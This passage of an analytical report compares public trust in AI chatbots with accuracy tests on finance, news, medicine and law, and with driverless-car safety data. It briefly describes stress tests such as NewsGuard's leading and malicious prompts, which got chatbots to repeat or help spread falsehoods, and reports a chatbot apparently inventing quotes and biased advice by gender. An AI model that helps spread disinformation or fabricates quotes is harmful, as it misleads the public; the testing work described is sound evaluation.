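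This method tests the whole course of advice rather than one reply, and it starts from requests that ordinary people wrote. But it assumes that people follow the chatbot's advice, and its results are only as reliable as the theory used to judge that advice. For example, GPT-5.2's advice implied unusual patience, which is a fault only if the person would rather spend more now.

Researchers can detect some bad advice without deciding what the best advice would be. Choukhmane and colleagues added "I am a man" or "I am a woman" to otherwise identical requests, and GPT-5.2 recommended putting more into shares when the request said "man". These labels accounted for about a third of the overall gap between the advice given to men and women, and differences in what men and women wrote accounted for the rest. Labels for race made almost no difference.

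The University of Georgia summary *Should a chatbot manage your bank account?* describes a study in which financial advice varied with race, gender and the chatbot used. According to Quartz (2026), the study covered seven chatbots and questions about emergency savings, retirement withdrawals and investments. The researchers did not consider the varying advice necessarily wrong, since more than one savings target can be reasonable. A difference that depends only on someone's race is harder to defend.

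### Robo-advisers and fraud detection

A robo-adviser is a program that typically asks a client a fixed set of questions and uses set rules to choose investments. Unlike a general chatbot, it is built specifically to improve people's financial decisions. Because a robo-adviser does one job, researchers can measure whether its users end up better off. Ahmed and colleagues cite an earlier FCA trial in which a simple robo-advice tool significantly improved borrowers' decisions about repaying debt.

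In their own trial of AI-written guidance, however, people who could use only a chatbot chose the right savings account less often than people who read questions and answers on an ordinary web page. The chatbot offered only preset questions, so the result may reflect the format more than the AI's knowledge.

Banks use AI to flag suspicious payments, but overall accuracy is a poor measure of these systems because fraud is rare. If one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, a system that never flags anything is 99.9% accurate but useless. A system that catches 90% of frauds and wrongly flags 1% of genuine payments is far more useful, even though its accuracy is only 99.0%. Out of 100,000 payments, it would flag 90 frauds and 999 genuine payments, so more than nine in ten of its alerts would be false alarms.

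Pollsters such as YouGov have asked people about AI in finance as a whole, which includes robo-advisers and fraud detection as well as chatbots. Tests of chatbots alone therefore cannot show whether people's distrust is justified. In April 2026 the FCA instead surveyed British consumers about specific uses of AI, including moving money, switching products, borrowing and investing.

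## How accurate AI is on the news

Only one person in five worldwide trusts news from chatbots. News is hard for chatbots because a correct answer can become wrong within hours, and a language model learns from text collected months before anyone uses it. To answer a question about this morning's events, a chatbot has to search the web, choose sources and summarise them. It may find no suitable article, pick an old one or misreport a good one.

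In tests from 2025 and 2026, the share of answers that failed ranged from about 4% to 90%. Much of that range comes from which questions the testers chose and how they defined failure.

### The broadcasters' study

In May and June 2025, 22 public broadcasters from 18 countries tested the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity with news questions in 14 languages. The BBC led the study and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, coordinated it. The full results are in the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025).

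All the broadcasters used the same 30 core questions, taken from audience questions such as "Is Trump starting a trade war?" They could add others on local issues. Journalists marked more than 3,000 answers, and the main percentages come from the 2,709 answers to core questions.

The journalists checked whether each answer was accurate, whether its sources supported it, whether it separated opinion from fact, whether it added opinions that the cited outlet had not expressed, and whether it gave a non-expert enough context. They rated each answer on each criterion as having no issues, some issues or significant issues. They found a significant issue on at least one criterion in 45% of answers, and an issue of any size in 81%.

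The 45% includes answers with any significant issue, not only false ones. Journalists found significant sourcing issues in 31% of answers, significant inaccuracies in 20% and a serious lack of context in 14%, and some answers had several of these problems. Subtracting the 20% from the 45% leaves 25% of answers that had a significant issue but no significant inaccuracy. An answer could contain only true statements and still count toward the 45% because it gave no link, or linked to a page that didn't support it.

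Bad sourcing matters to readers who want to check an answer. But it may have been more common in the test than in ordinary use, because each question began with an instruction that few people write, such as "Use BBC News sources where possible".

| Assistant | Any significant issue | Significant sourcing issue |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |

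Without Gemini, the headline figure would have been about 34%. The four assistants differed little on accuracy alone, with major problems in 18% to 22% of each one's answers.

Many of the inaccuracies were outdated facts. In late May 2025, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each named Francis as the current pope, although he had died in April and Leo XIV had succeeded him. Copilot's answer included the date of Francis's death. Of the 1,053 answers that contained direct quotes, 12% had significant problems with those quotes. Perplexity apparently made up two quotes about a strike by refuse collectors in Birmingham.

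The error rate depended heavily on the question. Excluding sourcing problems, 48% of answers about whether Trump was starting a trade war had a significant issue, as did 47% of answers about how many people had died in the Myanmar earthquake, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries were hosting the 2026 World Cup. The assistants often combined articles from different dates, which does little harm when the facts are settled but can produce a wrong death toll.

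The BBC had run a similar test six months earlier, in December 2024. In its own results, the share of answers with a significant issue fell from 51% to 37% between the two rounds. The share with significant accuracy problems fell from 31% to 25%, a drop that could be chance, because the BBC marked only 362 answers in the first round and 237 in the second. The first round used paid versions of some assistants and the second used free ones, so the comparison may understate the improvement. Other broadcasters got worse results than the BBC, including DW, Germany's international broadcaster, which found significant issues in 53% of the answers to its questions.

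Broadcasters have an interest in these findings, because chatbots compete with them for audiences and use their reporting. The EBU's press release, *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), also says that its members are pressing regulators to enforce the law on AI companies. The people who rated the chatbots' answers worked for these broadcasters, and deciding whether an answer had "some" or "significant" issues takes more judgement than identifying a factual error, such as naming the wrong pope.

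### Same-day news in 2026

Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, got much better results from newer models. Every day from 9 to 22 February 2026, they wrote questions about details in that day's articles from six regional BBC services, for a total of 2,100 questions. Six chatbots with web search answered in the article's language, choosing from five options.

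The researchers also added a false premise to some of the US and Canadian questions. For example, one BBC article described the nine people who had died in an avalanche, and the altered question asked about the six survivors. One of the wrong options repeated the description of the victims. The altered questions had a sixth option, that there was not enough information to answer.

| Chatbot | Correct on ordinary questions | Correct on questions with a false premise | Noticed the false premise |
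|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.6% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Grok 4 | 95.0% | 70% | 59% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7% | 55% | 80% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 90.4% | 46% | 78% |
| GPT-5 | 85.0% | 19% | 36% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.0% | Not tested | Not tested |

The scores on ordinary questions overstate how accurate chatbots are in everyday use, because people don't give them five answers to choose from. When the researchers tested both formats on one day in April, average accuracy was 86.9% with options and about 71% when the chatbots had to write their own answers. The strongest models' accuracy fell by 11 to 13 percentage points.

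But the questions were also harder than those most people ask. One was what date a district of Ankara had separated from its neighbour. The news was that the district's mayor had resigned, and a chatbot could explain the reasons well even if it got that date wrong.

Accuracy was between 88.9% and 91.3% in five of the six regions but only 79.3% in Hindi. The researchers' summary, Stanford HAI's *Reading Today’s Headlines Through AI* (2026), reports that even the five best models gave wrong answers to about 16% of Hindi questions, compared with 5% to 8% elsewhere. The models understood Hindi well enough, but their searches often missed the Hindi article and turned up an English source with different details. For example, one question was about the share of the world's merchant sailors who are Indian. The BBC Hindi article gave 7%, while English sources gave 10–12%. A chatbot that answered 10%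 got no credit, though it might have been marked correct with a different answer key.

Part of the Hindi gap may also come from the test itself. All the queries came from servers in the United States, where a search engine may favour English pages. BBC Hindi also carried more local stories, on which the models did worse in every language.

Searching was the main difficulty, as in more than 70% of the errors the chatbot had found nothing suitable or had used a source with different details. The BBC tries to stop AI companies from copying its site, which puts chatbots that respect publishers' restrictions at a disadvantage. Grok cited the BBC in 28.5% of its answers and GPT-5 in 0.2%. But Claude never cited the BBC and still scored 90.4%, so restricted access cannot fully explain GPT-5's lower score.

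The false-premise results are more worrying, because people do mix up names and events. But the researchers designed these questions to mislead, and each model answered only 100 of them, all in English. A chatbot that does well on accurate questions can do badly on ones with false premises, but the test didn't measure how often that happens in daily use. Noticing a false premise also didn't always lead to the right answer. Claude spotted 78% of the false premises in its reasoning but chose the right final answer only 46% of the time.

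The researchers have no obvious commercial stake in a high or low score, though two of them are affiliated with the company Together AI. A more specific concern is that Gemini 3 Flash wrote the questions and then got the highest score. The researchers consider its lead over Grok, less than one point, too small to rely on.

### Election answers

Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* describes a 2026 test that checked whole answers rather than single facts. The company put 3,136 prompts on politics, foreign affairs, the economy and other subjects to four chatbots. About 30% of the answers contained at least one factual error. The rate was 9% for ChatGPT, 25% for Gemini, 41% for Claude and 43% for Grok.

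Grok had the most errors in Forum AI's test and almost the fewest in Suzgun and colleagues'. The two tests used different marking and may have used different chatbot versions. A full answer fails if any part of it is wrong, as with the law-firm tasks in Harvey's test. Many of the errors Forum AI found were small, such as a stock price that was off by a few dollars, but others were serious. Gemini put the rise in some Arkansas health insurance premiums at 65% to 67%, when the approved average was about 22%.

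Forum AI's headline figure was that 90% of AI answers about elections were flawed, which includes answers with a partisan lean or a citation to a foreign state-controlled outlet. Nearly 36% contained a factual error, according to The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026), a reprinted Bloomberg story. The headline figure is more than twice the share with factual problems, as was the EBU's 45%.

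Forum AI used AI models to grade the answers, after adjusting the models until they agreed with its experts 86% of the time. They still disagreed 14% of the time, which is more than ChatGPT's error rate, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Forum AI is a startup that evaluates AI, so it benefits if people believe that AI companies need outside testing. Anthropic replied that it would welcome reviewing the underlying data and that it trains Claude to be politically even-handed. The other three companies did not comment.

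*New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) describes a larger test, commissioned by the non-profit Innovating for the Public Good, of 151,872 answers from seven AI products about the 2026 US midterms. *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), Bot Mutiny's summary of NPR's coverage, reports that in the October results, 13.9% of answers about how, when and where to vote were wrong or outdated, and 5.9% contained an error that could mislead a voter, for example about a deadline. On voting questions, Claude was wrong or outdated about one time in three and ChatGPT about one time in ten. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings. Still, two testers using different questions both found ChatGPT far more accurate than Claude, so it is less likely that either result is due to chance.

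### Tests that start from falsehoods

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tests chatbots on false claims that are spreading online. According to its *AI False Claims Monitor*, analysts choose ten claims they know to be false and put each to a chatbot in three ways: a neutral question about the claim, a leading request for details that assumes the claim is true, and a malicious request for help spreading it. An answer that repeats the claim fails, even if it adds a warning to be cautious.

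In August 2025, ten leading chatbots repeated false news claims in response to 35% of prompts, up from 18% a year earlier (NewsGuard, *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year*, 2025). After gaining web search, they also correctly rebutted more of the claims, 65% compared with 51%, because they no longer declined to answer any prompts. A year earlier, they had declined 31%.

Each audit uses only ten claims, so the results change a lot from month to month. NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) reported a rate of 20%. Its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reported just over 28% for January 2026.

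The type of prompt matters even more. Blachez (2026), in *Mistral’s Le Chat, Europe’s Leading Artificial Intelligence Chatbot, Repeats Falsehoods*, reports how often Le Chat repeated false claims about the war in Iran. In English, it did so for 1 of 10 neutral prompts, 6 of 10 leading prompts, which took the claim for granted, and 8 of 10 malicious prompts. Its overall rate of 50% is the average of the three. If nine in ten prompts were neutral and the rest were leading, the rate would be 15%. Even the neutral figure is very uncertain, because one failure in ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere from nearly zero to over 40%.

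In its *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology*, NewsGuard defends the leading and malicious prompts on the grounds that some people use chatbots in these ways. That is a good reason to run the test, but the overall rate is a poor guide to how chatbots handle ordinary questions, because the prompts are unusual and all of them concern falsehoods. Lacombled points out in *Misinformed AI* that NewsGuard also has a commercial interest, since it sells products against disinformation.

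NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a joint experiment in July that left out the malicious prompts. The experiment put 30 questions, half neutral and half leading, to six chatbots about false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran. The chatbots rebutted the stories about three-quarters of the time, and they left the falsehoods unchallenged less often than the first page of ordinary search results did. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse than the results below them. NPR, one of the broadcasters in the EBU study, competes with chatbots, which makes a result in their favour more convincing.

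Google objected that such questions are "rare" and that many of the answers counted as failures gave useful context and links. Microsoft said it encourages users to check the sources.

In a 2026 trial, Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation, asked chatbots neutral questions about claims it was about to debunk. In the first five months, it recorded 39 major errors by ChatGPT, Grok and several Gemini models, such as accepting an AI-generated picture of a damaged Ryanair window as real. It did not report how many answers it had checked, so there is no error rate to compare with the others. Fact-checkers also have some interest in showing that chatbots cannot replace them.

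OpenAI replied that it took the examples seriously but that Full Fact had not tested the ordinary ChatGPT. Full Fact had used an API, a connection meant for software developers, and had supplied links to social media posts rather than the images or videos themselves. The objection about links is strong where the question was whether a picture was genuine. The objection about the API also applies to Suzgun and colleagues, who used APIs, though with web search switched on.

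Google said that Full Fact had used outdated models, and that the Gemini website consistently debunked the same claims when it retested them. However, one of the three Gemini models Full Fact used was from the current generation. Google's retest was also easier because Full Fact had published its fact checks by then, and Full Fact had already seen some chatbots correct themselves by citing those fact checks. X did not comment on Grok's errors.

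### How the choice of questions changes the result

| Test | Questions | What counts as a failure | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| EBU, May–June 2025 | 30 questions from audiences | Significant inaccuracy | 20% |
| Suzgun and colleagues, February 2026 | Details from same-day BBC articles, with five options | Wrong option | 12% |
| Suzgun and colleagues, April 2026 | The same kind, without options | Wrong answer | About 29% |
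| Forum AI, 2026 | Prompts on politics, economics, health and other subjects | At least one factual error | About 30% |
| Bot Mutiny, October 2026 | How, when and where to vote | Wrong or outdated | 13.9% |
| NewsGuard, January 2026 | Known falsehoods, with neutral, leading and malicious prompts | Repeats the falsehood | Over 28% |
| NPR, July 2026 | Known falsehoods, with neutral and leading prompts | Does not fully rebut the falsehood | About 25% |

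Forum AI's 30% and NewsGuard's 28% in the table are similar only by coincidence. Forum AI's figure includes long answers with one wrong date, while NewsGuard's includes only answers that repeated a falsehood, often because someone had asked the AI to.

The assistants' rankings also depend on the questions asked. Perplexity had the fewest significant issues in the EBU study and Gemini had by far the most. Two months later, in NewsGuard's August 2025 audit, Perplexity repeated false claims 46% of the time and Gemini 17%, according to Euronews (2025). An assistant that links to its sources well can still be bad at judging whether they are trustworthy.

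The same effect appears in Russian. Sadeghi, Labbe and colleagues (2025), in *AI Misinformation Monitor*, found that chatbots failed on more than half of NewsGuard's Russian prompts. But Suzgun and colleagues found that accuracy on ordinary questions in Russian was within about two points of accuracy in English. Russian speakers may therefore get good answers about most events but poor ones about the subjects of Russian propaganda.

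### What a reader can expect

None of these testers drew a random sample of the news questions people ask chatbots, so any figure for a typical question is an estimate. On a simple question about a well-reported event whose facts have settled, a leading chatbot in 2026 probably gets the main point right about nine times in ten. Even the free assistants of mid-2025 had serious problems other than sourcing in only 9% to 18% of their answers to the EBU's easiest questions, and the models have improved since.

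A chatbot probably gets a specific detail from the past day right about four times in five, based on the strongest models' results without answer options. Accuracy is probably lower when the story is still changing or the question contains a mistake. A long answer to any question may be right on the main point and wrong on a detail, which happened in 9% to 43% of the answers Forum AI evaluated, depending on the chatbot.

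People who use a search engine instead of a chatbot also encounter errors. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran trials in which 2,858 people researched political issues with either a chatbot or a search engine. Both groups' knowledge improved by almost the same amount (UK AISI's *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?*). The trials used older chatbots, and the issues, such as immigration and climate change, were not breaking news.

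The nine-in-ten estimate could easily be off by several points either way, and by more for someone who reads the news in Hindi or uses a weaker free model. AI companies could narrow the range by giving outside researchers a random sample of real news questions, with the answers their chatbots gave at the time.

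## Where trust and accuracy diverge most

Trust polls and accuracy tests measure different things, so we can compare them only roughly, by considering how someone who knew the test results would answer the poll question. Respondents who give a much more favourable answer probably trust chatbots too much. Those who give a much less favourable answer probably trust them too little, unless they have another objection, such as privacy.

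By that standard, most people's level of trust is close to right. Trust is most clearly too low among people who don't use chatbots, for news and general health information. It is most clearly too high among a minority of users, who are confident enough that they might rely on a chatbot alone to judge whether a symptom can wait or when a legal deadline falls.

| Domain | Best trust figure | Best accuracy figure | Users | Non-users | How firm |
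|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 18% of users call the information highly accurate and 58% somewhat accurate (US, 2025); about 17% of non-users trust it (US, older poll) | Acceptable level of urgency in about 80% of written cases (2026) | About right on average, too trusting among some frequent users | Probably too little trust | Moderate |
| Law | About 80% of regular users and 46% of others trust it at least somewhat (UK, 2025) | 76.4% of marking points on everyday problems, best system (US, 2026) | Too much trust among those who trust it "very much" | Unclear | Weak |
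| Finance | 3% have a great deal of confidence and about 30% at least some (US, 2026, everyone) | 43% of answers passed strict marking (UK, 2026) | Unknown | About right on advice, too little trust on explanations | Weak |
| News | 44% of users and 17% of non-users trust it (global, 2026) | About 90% on settled events and 80% on details from the past day (estimates, 2026) | No clear mismatch | Probably too little trust on settled events | Weak to moderate |

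The survey question on medicine is the most useful measure of trust, because Pew asked people how accurate they found the information. Someone who had read the accuracy tests would probably choose "somewhat accurate", as most users did. The 18% who rated it more highly have good reason to if they mostly ask what terms in a test result mean, but they trust it too much if they also let the chatbot decide whether chest pain needs urgent care. The danger is greatest among frequent users, 45% of whom gave the higher rating.

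The figure for non-users comes from KFF's older poll, and the chatbots of the time may have justified some of their distrust. A 2026 study by two market research firms, summarised by Angus Reid Forum USA, found a similar divide. Among Americans who used AI for health care, 88% trusted it for that purpose, compared with 38% of non-users. Only 14% of the 1,043 respondents, or about 146 people, were users, so the 88% is a rough estimate. But a 50-point gap is far too large to be chance, and unless the two groups have different uses in mind, at least one group's trust does not match AI's accuracy.

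The trust figures for law were calculated from the British survey by Enock and Margetts, in the same way as the earlier figures for health. Trusting a chatbot "somewhat" is reasonable if the best system meets three-quarters of an expert's criteria. Trusting it "very much", as 18.7% of respondents did, is harder to defend. This conclusion is weak because it compares British trust figures with an American accuracy figure.

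The trust figure for finance comes from Gallup's poll with Edward Jones, which surveyed 5,075 adults aged 21 and over in March and April 2026 (The Commercial Record, 2026). *20% of Americans are already using AI for financial advice* (Morga, 2026) adds in its headline that "another 70% don't trust it". The 70% is roughly everyone who lacks even "some" confidence, and it may include many of the users, though the word "another" suggests two separate groups. Without a separate figure for users, nobody can tell whether they trust AI too much.

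Many people distrust chatbots as a source of news. Only 13% of US adults get news from them, according to the Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). Non-users' trust looks too low for questions about settled events, which leading chatbots usually get right. But trust in news in general is also low, so many of these sceptics may just have high standards. They would also be right to trust a chatbot's summary less than the original article, because the chatbot can add errors.

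### The Which? investigation

The British consumer group Which? avoided some of these problems by measuring trust and testing chatbots in the same country in the same month. In September 2025, the pollster Yonder surveyed 4,189 UK adults online for the group. About half (51%) used AI tools to search for information, according to *Consumer use and attitudes towards AI search tools*. Of those users, 47% trusted the results to a great or reasonable extent, 35% trusted them to some extent, and 15% had little or no trust in them. Great or reasonable trust was more common among people who used the tools at least a few times a week (64%) than among less frequent users (31%).

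The researchers also put 40 common questions on money, law, health and diet, and consumer rights and travel to six AI tools. Experts at Which?, including staff from its money and legal helplines, marked the 228 answers for accuracy, relevance, clarity, usefulness and ethical responsibility. An answer could lose marks for ethical responsibility if it lacked a prominent warning to consult a professional. The table compares each tool's combined score with the share of its users who trusted it "a fair amount" or "a lot".

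| Tool | Overall score | Users who trust it |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 71% | Not reported |
| Google AI Overviews (28 questions) | 70% | Not reported |
| Gemini | 69% | 70–72% |
| Copilot | 68% | 70–72% |
| ChatGPT | 64% | 70–72% |
| Meta AI | 55% | 60% |

Which? concluded that there was "a worrying mismatch" between people's trust and the standard of the answers, but the headline numbers do not show one, because 47% is a share of people and 55% to 71% are shares of the available marks. The level of trust also depended on the question. Fewer than half of users had reasonable trust in AI search tools in general, but at least 70% of the people who used ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot trusted that tool. People may think better of the tool they chose than of AI as a whole, or the different answer options may explain the gap.

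The individual answers are better evidence, because several contained mistakes that a user would have had little reason to suspect. According to Laughlin, in *Can you trust AI?*, each of the four subject areas included one question with a planted mistake or garbled wording. One of these asked how to invest a "£25k annual ISA allowance", although the allowance for this British tax-free savings account was £20,000. ChatGPT and Copilot accepted the wrong figure, so someone who followed their advice could have broken the tax rules. Gemini, Perplexity and even Meta AI, which had the lowest overall score, corrected it.

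The tools also failed on straightforward questions. When asked about slow broadband, ChatGPT, Google's AI Overviews and Meta AI did not recognise that only some providers have signed a voluntary code on speeds. Google's AI Overviews and Meta AI also wrongly told users they could leave any contract without a penalty. Gemini advised withholding money from a builder who had done a bad job, which could put the customer in breach of contract. Meta AI advised against vaping as a way to quit smoking, contrary to National Health Service advice. The tools often missed differences between the rules in different parts of the UK, particularly on legal questions.

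Which? did not publish error rates, so these examples cannot show how often users would encounter such mistakes. In response, OpenAI recommended ChatGPT's built-in search tool and said its latest default model, GPT-5, was its most accurate yet. Google pointed to the reminders in Gemini that users should check its answers.

Trust matched accuracy at the bottom of the ranking, where Meta AI had both the lowest score and the least trusting users. The ten-point gap in trust is too large to be chance. Its users may have noticed its mistakes, or they may have distrusted the company that owns Facebook. The match could also be a coincidence, because with only four tools, the least trusted would also score lowest one time in four by luck alone. Users trusted ChatGPT as much as Copilot and Gemini even though it scored four or five points lower, but a difference that small on 40 questions means little.

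Few people chose a tool for its accuracy. Only 28% of ChatGPT users and 19% of Meta AI users gave the quality of the results as a reason for choosing it, while 46% of ChatGPT users said they chose it because it was well known. If the better tools became more accurate, most people would not switch to them for that reason.

Frequent users trusted the tools more, but 36% of them often or always compared one AI tool's results with another's, against 11% of less frequent users. Comparing tools helps only when they make different mistakes. On compensation for delayed flights, all six tools suggested that passengers could claim only if the airline was at fault. But an airline that blames extraordinary circumstances has to prove it, and passengers may still be owed money if the airline could have taken reasonable steps to avoid the delay. Someone who compared the tools would have found that they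 agreed, and could have given up a valid claim.

Among AI users in the survey, 19% said they often or always used these tools instead of seeking professional advice on health, 17% on finance and 13% on law. The press release presents the finance figure as a share of everyone surveyed, but the fuller account presents it as a share of AI users, which would make it about 9% of UK adults.

### Does trust follow accuracy from one domain to another?

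If people had a good sense of what AI does well, they would trust it most where it is most accurate and least where it is least accurate. But four domains can be ranked in only 24 ways, so two unrelated rankings would match perfectly one time in 24, or about 4% of the time. Three more orders differ from a perfect match only by a swap of two neighbours, so the chance of a perfect or nearly perfect match is one in six.

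Choosing among several surveys and tests makes a match by chance much more likely. Three trust rankings and three accuracy rankings can be paired in nine ways. Even if all six were random, the chance of at least one perfect match would be about 32%.

No survey ranks trust in all four domains, and those that cover three of them rank law differently depending on what they ask. In Enock and Margetts's survey, which asked about trust, law came first, followed by health and elections. In the Which? figures on relying on AI to replace professionals, health came first, followed by finance and law. When Pew asked Americans where AI would have a positive impact, medical care ranked first, followed by criminal justice and news.

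Accuracy rankings are no more stable. For each domain, the table gives a high score, a score on fairly ordinary questions and a low score, all from the tests already described.

| Domain | High score | Ordinary questions | Low score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 94.9% named a relevant condition, from the full case (2024 models) | 66% gave the right level of urgency (January 2026) | Under 34.5% named a relevant condition, when the public asked (2024 models) |
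| Law | 88.5% on tasks that mostly supply the text (October 2026) | 76.4% of points on everyday problems (November 2026) | Under 10% of complete law-firm tasks (May 2026) |
| Finance | Over 90% of definitions rated 4 or 5 out of 5 on every criterion (GPT-3.5 and GPT-4) | 43% of answers on household finance (2026) | 12% of answers to the hardest household questions (2026) |
| News | 95.6% of same-day questions, with answer options (February 2026) | 80% without a significant inaccuracy (mid-2025) | 19% of questions with a false premise (GPT-5, February 2026) |

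Scores depend far more on the kind of question than on the domain. The high scores are within about seven points of one another across domains, while the high and low scores within each domain differ by at least 60 points. News ranks first on the high scores and the ordinary questions, and medicine ranks first on the low scores. Law ranks last on both the high and low scores and second on the ordinary questions.

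Combining the surveys suggests that people trust AI most in medicine, followed roughly by law, finance and news, though medicine and law are almost tied and the order of finance and news rests on polls with different questions and populations. On ordinary questions, AI is most accurate in news, followed by law, medicine and finance. The two rankings agree on two of the six pairs of domains, with both medicine and law above finance. Random rankings would agree on three pairs on average. There is therefore no sign that people trust AI more in the domains where it is more accurate, but four domains are too few to rule it out.

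A better test would ask about tasks instead of domains. Pollsters could ask the same people how far they would trust a chatbot with tasks such as explaining a medical term, quoting today's savings rates, checking a contract clause or saying whether a rash needs a doctor. Ten such tasks can be ranked in 3,628,800 ways, so even partial agreement between the rankings for trust and measured accuracy would be hard to attribute to chance. The public's judgement might also look better on this test, since someone who trusts a chatbot to define "annuity" but not to choose one has a sound view that a question about "finance" cannot record.

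### Has trust risen as models improved?

Models became far more accurate between 2023 and 2026, but Americans' general attitudes to AI did not improve to match. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), based on a survey with Bentley University, reports that the share who think AI does more harm than good rose from 31% in 2025 to 39% in 2026, almost back to its 2023 level of 40%. The share who trust businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 31% to 27%, but remained slightly above its 2023 and 2024 levels. Among adults under 30, it fell from 30% to 20%.

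The change was larger in health care, where 42% of Americans were open to AI being part of their care, down from 52% in 2024 (Ohio State University Wexner Medical Center, 2026). The polling firm SSRS interviewed 1,007 adults for the survey in January 2026. If the 2024 sample was about as large, a ten-point fall is well beyond what chance would likely produce.

Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports that overall confidence in AI to act in the public interest barely changed between late 2024 and August 2026, ending at 46%. Over the same period, confidence fell from 56% to 44% among Democrats and rose from 45% to 56% among Republicans. The online sample of 5,154 people was not random, though the researchers weighted it to match the population.

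Both parties' supporters have access to the same chatbots, so a change in accuracy cannot easily explain why their opinions moved in opposite directions. The change from a Democratic to a Republican president between the two surveys is a more likely reason. When asked about the public interest, people may think about who controls and regulates AI. Someone might also trust businesses less with AI because they fear for their job, or refuse AI in their own care because they want to talk to a doctor. More accurate answers would not remove any of these objections.

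Gallup's survey also asked whether AI does certain tasks better than people, worse, or about as well. This question is much closer to one about accuracy, and opinion of AI improved on it. Between 2023 and 2026, the share who said AI does worse than people fell by seven percentage points for driving, six for financial advice and five for medical advice. Most of the change was towards "about as well" rather than "better". Americans' opinion of AI's abilities therefore improved slightly even as they became warier of its effects.

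Public opinion of AI improved only a little compared with the models themselves. Tech.co reported that in 2023, 62% of Americans said AI was worse than people at giving medical advice and 68% said it was worse at driving. Subtracting the declines since then gives about 57% and 61% for 2026. If respondents were thinking of written medical advice, most of them probably underrate AI, since doctors in OpenAI's own study preferred a chatbot's replies to those of other doctors. If they were thinking of a consultation, with an examination and a doctor who asks the right questions, their view is easier to defend.

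Opinions of AI's performance worsened in at least one respect. In the Ohio State survey, the share who believed that AI could make some health care processes more efficient fell from 64% to 55%. Efficiency is part of how well AI performs, though it is different from accuracy.

Growing use alone should have raised average trust. The Rutgers researchers found that the share of Americans who had used a major AI tool rose from 50% to 72% in less than two years. In KFF's poll, about 36% of users and 17% of non-users trusted chatbots on health. If those two rates had stayed the same and new users had come to share the views of existing ones, average trust would have risen by about four points. If it stayed flat instead, trust could have fallen among users, or new users could be more sceptical than the early ones.

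Using AI also doesn't seem to teach people much about how it works. In the Rutgers survey, 82% of daily users said they understood the basics, compared with 59% of all adults. But when asked to judge whether 12 statements about AI were accurate, daily users got 49% right on average and all adults got 48%, while random guessing would average 50%. People can learn from experience which answers to trust without knowing how a chatbot produces them, but daily users' confidence in their understanding of AI is weak evidence that they have.

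### Driverless cars

There is far better evidence of what happens when people rely on driverless cars than when they rely on chatbots. Companies that run driverless cars in the United States have to report every crash in which anyone claims an injury, while chatbot companies don't have to report when a user comes to harm after following an answer.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. They were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, whoever was at fault, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas, a reduction of 82%. For crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, the reduction was 95%.

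Waymo did these calculations itself, but it used public crash reports and publishes the data so that other researchers can check them. The human rate is partly an estimate, because Waymo raised it to account for the roughly 32% of injury crashes that police never hear about. Without that adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.56 and the reduction about 74%, which is still large. The comparison leaves out human driving on freeways, and a good record in Phoenix does not guarantee one in a city with heavy snow.

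The public remains wary of self-driving vehicles. In early 2025, the American motoring association AAA found that six in ten US drivers were afraid to ride in one, while 13% would trust one, up from 9% a year earlier (Puma, *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists*). In a Pew survey from February 2026, 71% of respondents said they would be not too comfortable or not at all comfortable riding in one (Bishop, 2026, *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car*).

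People can believe that a driverless car is safe and still dislike having no way to stop it, so their fear and discomfort don't measure how often they expect it to crash. The surveys also asked about driverless cars in general, including those of companies without a record like Waymo's. A survey of 8,567 US adults in early 2026 asked a more direct question. *America meets the self-driving car*, by Batur and Pendyala, reports that only about one in five trusted AI-powered transportation to be more reliable. That is too little trust for cars like Waymo's on the streets where they already operate, and the evidence for this verdict is firmer than for any of the four chatbot domains.

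Trust has not simply risen with the safety record, either. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026) tracked how far drivers trusted each level of automation to make a crash less likely. Trust fell for cars that drive themselves under some conditions, as Waymo's do, and for cars that could drive themselves anywhere, which do not yet exist. It rose for systems that steer and control speed while the driver stays in charge. The foundation suggests that news coverage of robotaxis may have shaped these views, including reports of cars passing stopped school buses and driving through police scenes. Such behaviour is a real fault, but it would not appear in a count of injury crashes if nobody got hurt.

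People who have ridden in a driverless car are much more comfortable with them. Batur and Pendyala found that 72% of past riders would be comfortable riding alone in one, compared with 21% of everyone else. In the Pew survey, 40% of past riders would be very or extremely comfortable, compared with 5% of other people. People who were already comfortable were probably more likely to take a ride, so the ride itself may explain only part of the gap.

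Past riders' views are closer to the crash data, but they can hardly have learned this from their own trips, because even a lifetime without an injury crash would be weak evidence of whether Waymos or human drivers are safer. At the rates Waymo reports, the chance of an injury crash on a five-mile trip is about 1 in 53,000 with a human driver and 1 in 300,000 in a Waymo. Someone who took two such trips a day for 50 years would have about a 50% chance of never being in an injury crash if humans drove, and about an 89% chance in Waymos.

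## Experiments on why people trust wrong answers and reject right ones

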